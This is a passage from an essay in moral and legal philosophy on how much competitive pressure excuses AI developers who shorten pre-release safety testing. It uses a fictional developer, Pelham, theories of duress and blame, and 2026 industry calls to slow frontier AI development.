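There is a practical reason too. Kelly points out that people need fairly simple principles to guide them, and that principles become cumbersome if we write every hardship into them. If Pelham added exceptions to its eight-week rule for a rival's release or a nervous investor, its managers would have to argue, on the Friday when they were least able to judge, about whether an exception applied.

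If each breach lowered the standard, the least careful developer would end up setting it for everyone. Hand refused to allow this in the tugboat trade. Lowering the standard would also be unfair to Pelham's fourth rival. Under the eight-week standard, that company did what was required and can complain that Pelham took its customers by doing less. Under a three-week standard, its extra five weeks would be a voluntary sacrifice, and it would have no grounds for that complaint. The public would also find the decline harder to notice, because an auditor who now reports that one developer in five meets the standard would report that all five do, even though safety had not improved.

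The standard can still change. If developers never find anything in the last five weeks of an eight-week test, the test is too long, and they should publish the evidence and argue for a shorter one.

### What an excused developer still owes

Even if Pelham had such a good excuse that its managers deserved hardly any blame, it would still have to admit that it cut the test and tell its customers what it had not checked. It should run the missing tests on the model people are now using, and fix or withdraw the model if the tests reveal a serious flaw. It would owe compensation to anyone the flaw had already harmed, and it should test its next model for the full eight weeks.

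Kelly compares these duties to tort law, the law of civil wrongs. A court usually decides whether someone has to pay for harm by asking how a reasonably prudent person would have behaved. A defendant who meant well and did her best may still have to pay.

Compensation doesn't prove that the company did wrong, though. As Kelly notes, someone who damages property while heroically saving a life may have to pay the owner. The duty to finish the test is better evidence that the standard has not changed, because if three weeks of testing had been enough, the company would have nothing left to finish.

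Pelham owes most of this immediately, before anyone has decided how much to blame it. A hospital's security staff need to know which tests are missing, no matter how frightened the managers were. The patients do not have to sympathise with the managers either. Kelly thinks a wrongdoer can be worthy of compassion without anyone having a duty to feel it, and that such a duty would slight the people who suffered.

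### A standard that nobody can afford

Philosophers often say that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. A developer might therefore argue that a safety standard is invalid if no company can afford to meet it.

Kelly answers that moral standards make sense as long as people can generally meet them, even if some individuals can't. This answer covers Pelham, which had cash for two years and could have waited. It would not be enough if five weeks' delay would bankrupt every developer, but each developer could still meet the standard by holding its model back. Similarly, the owner of a bus company that can't afford new brakes can keep the buses in the garage. The company may go out of business if he does, which is a reason to sympathise with him if he sends them out.

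The developers might try to justify missing the eight-week standard by arguing that if all the careful companies closed, only careless ones would be left. If that argument succeeded, the standard would have been a mistake from the start, and nobody would need an excuse for missing it.

More likely, each developer could wait eight weeks without falling behind if the others waited too. They would then need an agreement or a regulator to make sure everyone waited. Lowering the standard to three weeks would make this harder, because they would no longer agree on what they were all supposed to do.

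### Dan-Cohen's two sealed rooms

Even if everyone accepts the eight-week standard in principle, regular leniency could make it meaningless. Silver and Garofalo worry that if competition excuses all companies, their duties will exist only "in some academic sense". Criminal lawyers have the same worry about duress. *Purposes and Effects in Criminal Law* notes that the defense spares people who are less to blame but might weaken deterrence.

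*Decision Rules and Conduct Rules*, by the legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen (1984), starts from Jeremy Bentham's observation that "Let no man steal" and an order to judges to hang convicted thieves are different laws for different people. Berman draws on this distinction between conduct rules and decision rules. Dan-Cohen then proposes a thought experiment in which the public and the officials live in separate soundproof rooms, so that each group hears only its own rules. He calls this "acoustic separation".

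Dan-Cohen's main example is duress. The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen thought the law should be clearest when the temptation to commit a crime is strongest. Others thought it unfair to punish someone for giving in to a threat that the judge might have given in to as well. In Dan-Cohen's imaginary world, lawmakers can satisfy both sides by telling the public never to commit the crime and telling judges not to punish anyone who committed it under duress. The public doesn't know about the defence, so nobody gives in because of it.

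Dan-Cohen thinks real legal systems come closer to this than we might expect, because ordinary people don't hear everything that judges say to one another. The Legal Theory Lexicon (2003) describes how a judge could announce that ignorance of the law is no excuse, then acquit an ignorant defendant on a technical ground about his mental state that only lawyers would understand. Dan-Cohen offers this as an interpretation of the law, without recommending it.

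A regulator could not keep a secret of this kind from frontier developers, who have lawyers to read every decision. Dan-Cohen wonders in a footnote whether people in the public's room could work out the judges' rules from the pattern of outcomes. With only five developers, one or two light fines would reveal the pattern. He also sees a problem with people who move between the rooms, and asks whether we should imagine a device at each door that makes them forget the rules they learned in the other room. An official who leaves a regulator to work for Pelham will remember the regulator's rules. Pelham's managers are also the first people to judge their own conduct, and they can't hide a lenient rule from themselves.

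Secrecy would be wrong even if it worked. In *Rule-Violations and Wrongdoings* (2002), the philosopher Antony Duff argues that it has no place in the law of a liberal society because its purpose is to deceive people about what they must do and what will happen if they don't.

A regulator can be lenient in public if it chooses carefully what to be lenient about. Suppose waiting five weeks would cost Pelham $50 million in profit, and the usual fine for cutting a test is $80 million. If the regulator halves the fine for developers under pressure, Pelham pays $40 million and comes out $10 million ahead. The regulator could instead split the fine into $50 million to take back what Pelham gained and $30 million to reflect blame. It would never reduce the first part, but might reduce the second to $10 million if Pelham had a good excuse. Pelham would then pay $60 million, so cutting the test would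 lose money even for a developer that knew the rule. (This assumes that the regulator always finds out. If it caught only half of these cuts, it would have to take back twice the gain.)

### Excuses claimed in advance

A company may also write the leniency into its rules. Suppose that after the release, Pelham adds a sentence to its safety policy: "If a competitor is about to release a comparable model, we may end testing after three weeks." OpenAI's competitor clause is more careful because it takes the risk to the public into account, while Pelham's depends only on what the competitor does.

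Such a rule needs a justification, since nobody can sensibly plan to be excused. Duff explains that an excuse gives other people a reason not to blame someone afterwards, but is not normally something she can properly consider while deciding. He imagines someone who thinks: "if I am so terrified by a threat that I cannot think straight", the law lets me give in, and I am that terrified, so I will. Anyone who can reason like this is thinking straight, which disproves his excuse. Pelham would disprove its own excuse in the same way if it calmly wrote in March that it would be under too much pressure in June to finish a test.

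Some plans to give in to pressure are sensible. A bank can print an instruction for its clerks to hand over the money if a robber points a gun at them. Duff thinks a clerk who hands over £10,000 under such a threat does nothing wrong, because we should not ask her to risk her life for the bank's money. The bank can print the rule because it has a justification, which Pelham lacks.

Duff allows a frightened person to take some account of an excuse before acting. He discusses two defendants who lied in court because they had been threatened with serious injury. A witness in that position might admit that she should resist, but ask whether she *must*. Duff thinks she deserves to be told honestly that resisting is the ideal, but that it takes more courage than we can condemn people for lacking.

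This answer depends on what someone would lose by resisting pressure and what giving in would do to others, so a developer could not fairly use it to treat the eight-week standard as a mere ideal. The witness faced serious injury. If Pelham risked losing only some customers, it would have to finish testing for attacks on hospitals.

Managers can have an excuse for adopting a bad policy. Perhaps Pelham's only investor threatened to withdraw that afternoon unless the managers added the sentence. We might blame them less for adding it, but they would have months to remove it before the next release. If they left it in and relied on it, they would need a new excuse. If a regulator then punished them in full, they could hardly complain that they had counted on leniency. As *A Societal Reliance Theory of Criminal Duress* observes, the values of reliance and fair warning do not fit excuses like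 duress.

Predicting a failure is different from planning or permitting it. If Pelham's safety team warns the board that the managers will probably give in next time, the board has a reason to take the decision away from them.

### The first breach and the fifth

Suppose Pelham never adds the sentence but releases a new model every six months. Each time, a rival is about to release a model too, and Pelham stops testing after three weeks. Suppose also that the skipped weeks of testing would reveal a serious flaw in one model out of 20.

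| | First breach | Fifth breach, two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | Eight weeks | Eight weeks, unless there is new evidence about the tests |
| Chance that Pelham has released at least one model with such a flaw | 5% | 23% |
| Testing still to finish | 5 weeks | 25 weeks, if it never caught up |
| Could it afford to wait? | Yes, it had cash for two years | It has also had two years to prepare for a delay |
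| Could it have counted on leniency? | It had no earlier decision to go by | Yes, if the regulator was lenient the first four times |
| Was there a plan? | The managers decided that week | In practice yes, though nobody wrote it down |
| Did it foresee the pressure? | It should have, when it promised delivery by the end of June | Yes, from four releases of its own |
| Blame | Slightly reduced, at most | Full |

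With these figures, there is a 77% chance that five models in a row would have no such flaw. Pelham's five releases without a problem are therefore what we would expect even if the missing tests are worth running. Pelham could learn much more by running those tests on all five models, as it already ought to. If they found nothing, that would be some evidence for a shorter standard.

Repetition does not always make a person more blameworthy. Someone who steals food every week because she has no money and nowhere to get help may be no more to blame for the fifth theft than for the first. This is because, under Kelly's test for prior fault, a wrongdoer is at fault for her difficult circumstances only if she ought to have avoided them and could have done so "without undue burden". The woman had no such opportunity, but Pelham has had one after every release. It could have started its tests earlier,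 or stopped promising customers a date that left no time for them. It did neither, so its failure to prepare is prior fault, and that fault grows each time it lets another six months go by.

Repeated breaches also change what we can infer about the company. Kelly thinks that when we blame someone, we partly judge how far others can rely on her to meet reasonable moral expectations. After one shortened test, a hospital might believe Pelham's promise to finish the next one, but after five, the hospital should expect Pelham to stop at three weeks again and should arrange its own protection.

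## What a pressured developer must do to earn a lighter judgment

Pelham deserved at most a slight reduction in blame for its first shortened test, and none for its fifth. Other developers will fall at many points between these two cases, and a fair critic needs some way to judge how much blame each deserves.

Nelkin (2016), in *Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness*, argues that how much blame someone deserves can depend partly on how difficult the right act was and how much it would have required them to sacrifice. Both vary by degree, so mitigation does too. A developer that would have lost 40% of its customers by finishing a test faced a harder choice than one that would have lost 2%, but there is no percentage between the two at which a developer goes from guilty to excused.

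Nelkin thinks leading theories of responsibility overlook difficulty. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, for example, hold people responsible if the process behind their act responds to reasons. Suppose two chief executives respond to reasons equally well, but if they waited five weeks, one would lose a bonus and the other his company. Even a precise measure of how well they respond to reasons wouldn't distinguish between them, so the theory needs a separate measure of difficulty.

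Some difficulties don't reduce blame at all. Hartford (2022), in *Difficulty & quality of will*, argues that a difficulty reduces blame only so far as it makes us doubt that the wrongdoer cared too little. If I promise to attend your piano recital and miss it because of a snowstorm, I may still care about you. If I miss it on a mild evening because supporting my friends bores me, going would also have been hard, but only because I didn't care enough. Pelham's managers may truthfully say that they found a five-week wait almost unbearable, but this doesn't reduce their blame if the wait was hard because they thought constantly about growth and hardly ever about hospitals.

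Hartford also discusses a dying boy who asks his father to chop down a tree for a bonfire and his mother to hit two home runs in her softball game. Both parents fail. The father only had to be willing to do the work, but the mother may have failed even though she wanted nothing more than to succeed. Pelham is like the father, because only its own decision kept it from finishing the test. A developer whose test laboratory flooded in the fourth week would be more like the mother.

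Going to great trouble to do wrong makes a person more blameworthy. In another of Hartford's examples, a wife who is afraid of driving drives across half the country to have an affair. Pelham's chief executive had to persuade the other managers and then tell two employees to certify a test that had not finished. The trouble he took shows how much he wanted the release.

Some philosophers think difficulty affects only whether and how we should express blame, not how blameworthy someone is. A regulator could often set the same fine whether or not it accepts this view.

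### Six things to weigh

A critic judging a developer under competitive pressure should ask:

1. How large was the loss it faced, and how likely?
2. Did it have to break the standard to avoid that loss?
3. How serious was the danger to other people?
4. Had it helped to put itself under pressure?
5. Was it candid about what it had left undone, and when?
6. Had it tried to change the conditions that caused the pressure?

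The first two answers decide whether competitive pressure mitigates anything, so we can't simply add up all the answers. If a developer risked little, or could easily have avoided the loss, no amount of candour will turn the pressure into an excuse. But the developer doesn't have to prove that disaster was certain, since Silver and Garofalo ask only that a company could reasonably expect its misconduct to prevent the disadvantage.

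The more a developer endangers others, the larger the loss it must have faced for competitive pressure to count as an excuse. Hughes (2019) argues that Kantian ethics lets a business leave false information where a competitor's hackers might find it. It typically does not let a business break a norm that protects third parties on the grounds that a competitor has broken it. This limit concerns what a company may do, but the reason for it also applies to excuses. Hospital patients, unlike the hackers, did nothing to bring the harm on themselves, so only a grave loss could do much to excuse endangering them.

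A developer that is at fault for being exposed to pressure loses some of its remaining mitigation. This could happen with pressure from investors. Sam Altman said in September 2026 that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's stock-market listing, according to Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, and AI shares fell that week after several companies' leaders called for a slowdown. Anthropic listed its shares in November. A developer that goes public after seeing this can foresee that investors may punish it for a delay, so a falling share price would be a weak excuse unless the developer had arranged in advance to withstand a fall.

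A developer that skips some tests has a better claim to a lighter judgment if it publishes a list of them on the day of the release. A hospital can then keep the model off its network until the tests are finished. This makes the release less dangerous and shows that the developer had some concern for patients when it acted. If the developer admits the omission a month later, it is only doing what it already owed, and it is no less guilty for the release. A late admission still has some value as evidence, because a company that volunteers bad news is easier to believe about its finances.

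### Heath's duty to lobby

Joseph Heath treats the last of the six questions as a precondition for pleading competition. As Silver and Garofalo report his view, a company has this excuse only if it has lobbied for a system that would have prevented it from acting wrongly. One of his cases is the American pulp and paper industry around 2009 and 2010, when a regulatory loophole rewarded companies for burning more fossil fuel. They did so to avoid bankruptcy, although this clearly harmed the environment. To plead competition, a paper company would presumably have had to ask the government to close the loophole that was keeping it in business.

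Silver and Garofalo agree that lobbying can be a duty, because pressing for better rules is unlikely to cost a company enough to put it at a competitive disadvantage. Competition therefore can't excuse a company that never does it. They say the same about short-term help in an emergency, such as making protective equipment during the Covid-19 pandemic. Ventilators were a possible exception because they were so expensive to make and required factories to change over. The excuse for failing in a duty gets stronger as the duty gets more expensive.

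Lobbying is a duty because it costs little, but the low cost also makes it weak evidence of good faith. Suppose Pelham spends $200,000 a year asking for a testing law that it expects never to pass, and saves $50 million each time it cuts a test. We could infer almost nothing from the lobbying about whether Pelham would accept the law. The content of the lobbying also matters. Calling for a world summit on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would not have kept Pelham's test running, whereas a law requiring eight weeks of testing would have prevented Pelham from cutting it short.

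A rule in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy resembles Heath's condition. When Anthropic uses marginal-risk analysis as part of its defense for going ahead, its Risk Report must describe the steps the company took to raise public awareness and "to encourage appropriate regulatory action", including its dealings with policymakers and other developers.

Heath requires a company to lobby, but Anthropic commits only to describing its lobbying. A report that listed one meeting with a senator would arguably comply, though where the policy requires their approval, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust could withhold it. Anthropic also sets policy goals in a public Frontier Safety Roadmap and promises to grade itself on them, but says they are not hard commitments. The reporting rule covers efforts to encourage regulation, so Anthropic could arguably leave out a bill it tried to weaken. A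 better rule would cover every position the company took on a safety bill, including positions its trade associations took with its money, so that outsiders could check the answer to the sixth question.

### What developers asked for in 2026

Employees of frontier developers asked for outside help in July 2026, when 1,386 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement about the danger that automated AI research could outrun human control. It describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, which is a more modest request than a slowdown itself. They included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, but the statement did not bind their companies. John Schulman, chief scientist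 at Thinking Machines, added that he would like developers to start designing these tools before the government got involved.

On 6 September Pachocki wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes him, along with the US Treasury Secretary's reply to calls to slow down, that America cannot pause because China won't.

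Amodei published a plan six days later. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

- each frontier developer gives outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has;
- developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress;
- democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone and said that the other two needed others' cooperation. Within a day, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei, according to Martin. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. VandeHei and Allen (2026) point out in *AI leaders beg* that eleven weeks after Amodei's essay there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

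Three developers spoke publicly again on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law and described what Anthropic was already doing. Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

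| Developer | What it wanted everyone to do | What it took on by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Accept a law requiring risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next | Embedded evaluators, an experimental 14-day wait, and a delay of at least six weeks to its next model's pretraining |
| OpenAI | Agree on limits, and prove that safeguards work before passing each one | A pledge not to build superintelligence at the cost of human control |
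| Google DeepMind | Join a global pact on human control | Nothing specific that VandeHei and Allen report |

OpenAI's pledge sounds like the most drastic of these. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes Altman and Brockman saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control. But how much the pledge binds OpenAI depends on who decides that control is in danger, and a company under pressure has a motive to decide that it isn't. Anthropic's promises are smaller and much easier to check, because anyone with access to the company's records can verify the 14-day period.

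Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed training for six weeks mainly to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment. No security incident forced the delay. Six weeks is a week longer than Pelham would have had to wait, though the comparison is loose because putting off the start of training is easier than holding back a finished product while a rival launches. Still, a developer that says it can't wait five weeks now has to explain why Anthropic could wait six.

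### The critics

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, thinks these steps help but don't go nearly far enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates the pretraining delay will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. He suspects his model slightly underestimates the effect. He expects more from the 14-day wait, which he estimates would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of fastest progress. He would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China.

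Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because Lifland is estimating how much time the world gains, not how much ground Anthropic gives up to its competitors. On Nelkin's account, that sacrifice is relevant to how much credit Anthropic deserves, though Lifland's figure is more relevant to how safe people are.

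Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects to Anthropic's whole strategy. Amodei wants Anthropic to stay near the front so that competitors will copy its safety practices, which he calls a race to the top. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this leads others to race towards superintelligence too, and that the practices they would copy are still badly inadequate. This amounts to a charge of prior fault, since a developer can't fully excuse itself by pointing to a race that it is helping to drive. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but he thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall.

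David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, makes nearly the opposite complaint. He calls Amodei's proposed law "regulatory capture" because large companies can afford its fixed costs and small ones can't. If Anthropic were lobbying to gain that advantage, it would deserve no credit. But a rule can benefit the company that proposes it and still protect the public, so a better test is whether the company has tried to limit its advantage. Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance work, which counts somewhat against Sacks's reading.

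Worse, companies may ask for rules in public and fight them in private. Curi and colleagues quote Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, who wrote in September that technology companies had a long history of paying lobbyists and trade associations "to do the very opposite" of what they say. His charge is general and does not establish that any particular developer did this in 2026. OpenAI is on record as opposing SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest models, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. A developer can oppose one bill and want another, and some objections to safety bills are good. But a developer that opposes the only bill with a chance of passing should say which bill it would support.

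### Does asking to be restrained help?

A hostile reader could treat all these statements as confessions. If Pelham's chief executive had told Congress that short tests endangered hospitals and had then cut a test short, he could not claim he didn't know the danger.

His testimony would prove what he knew, but he would have known it without testifying. Imagine two fishing captains who have read a survey showing that boats are overfishing their bay. Both keep fishing, but only the first petitions for a catch limit. The petition makes it easier to prove what he knew, which might make us more annoyed with him, but the second captain knew just as much and did less. Only a captain who had no way of learning about the survey would have a better excuse than the first.

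The first captain in the fishing example has a better excuse than developers would in most AI cases. If he stays in harbour, the other boats may catch the fish he leaves, so a limit on everyone may be the only solution. Some of what developers are asking for also requires joint action, because no single company can slow the whole frontier. A developer that has argued seriously for a joint slowdown deserves somewhat less blame for taking part in the race. But Pelham could have finished its test without anyone else's agreement, so calling for global coordination would not excuse the missing five weeks.

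Asking for a law also becomes less persuasive with time. A developer that asks in September and sees no sign of a law by December must decide what to do without one, and should then do as much as it can manage alone. Anthropic's 14-day wait is roughly a sixth to a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. If safety requires the longer wait, and Anthropic one day cites competition as its reason for stopping at 14 days, it would have to show why it could not wait even one day longer.

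### Three developers that made the same cut

Suppose Pelham and two other fictional developers, Orme and Lydd, each plan eight weeks of tests but stop after three because a rival is about to release a model. The five weeks they each skipped would have covered attacks on hospital networks, and their models are equally dangerous.

| | Pelham | Orme | Lydd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely cost of waiting | $50 million in profit | $50 million in profit | A 60% chance of closing, with 400 jobs lost |
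| Other ways to limit the loss | Several, all untried | Several, all untried | Tried a loan, a buyer and a limited release, and all failed |
| Prior fault | Promised customers a date that left too little time | The same | Little: it had saved enough for a three-month delay, but a fire in its data centre used up the money |
| Candour | Told nobody | Listed the missing tests on the day of release | The same as Orme |
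| Effort to change the conditions | None | Two years of campaigning for a law requiring eight-week tests | Paid fees to a trade association that opposed that law |

Lydd deserves the least blame. It is the only one of the three that faced a grave and likely loss, and it broke the standard only after its other options had failed. It still did wrong, and its excuse is far from complete because of the danger to patients.

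Orme has the next-best case for a lighter judgment, but a clearly weaker one. It could have waited, so competition reduces its blame very little. However, its managers warned hospitals in time and had worked for a law that would have stopped Orme, which is evidence that they cared about patients to some extent. Pelham deserves the most blame, because it was under no more pressure than Orme and did neither of these things.

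If a regulator based up to $30 million of a fine on blame, it might charge Pelham the full amount, Orme $25 million and Lydd $15 million, though the ranking is much easier to defend than the exact amounts.

Orme should not rank below Pelham for having campaigned for the standard it broke. Pelham had also approved an eight-week test and knew what it was dropping, and ranking Orme lower for speaking up would make keeping quiet about danger the safest course for every developer. Some reasonable judges would still put Orme last, perhaps because it gained people's trust by campaigning and then let them down. That is a real wrong, and it would weigh more if hospitals had bought Orme's model because of the campaign.

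Others would not reduce Lydd's blame at all, perhaps because no company's survival can count for much against the lives of patients who never agreed to the risk. They would blame all three companies nearly equally. They disagree with a more lenient judge about how much 400 jobs should count, and no list of factors can settle that disagreement.

Heath's condition gives a second reason. Taken strictly, it rules out Lydd's plea altogether, because Lydd was helping to pay for the defeat of the bill that would have made its rival wait too. It seems better to count Lydd's association fees as prior fault, in proportion to the difference they made. One member's fees probably did not decide the bill's fate, and they did not make Lydd's danger of closing any less real. But a judge who disagreed would have a fair point, since Lydd could easily have written to the association at any time to object.
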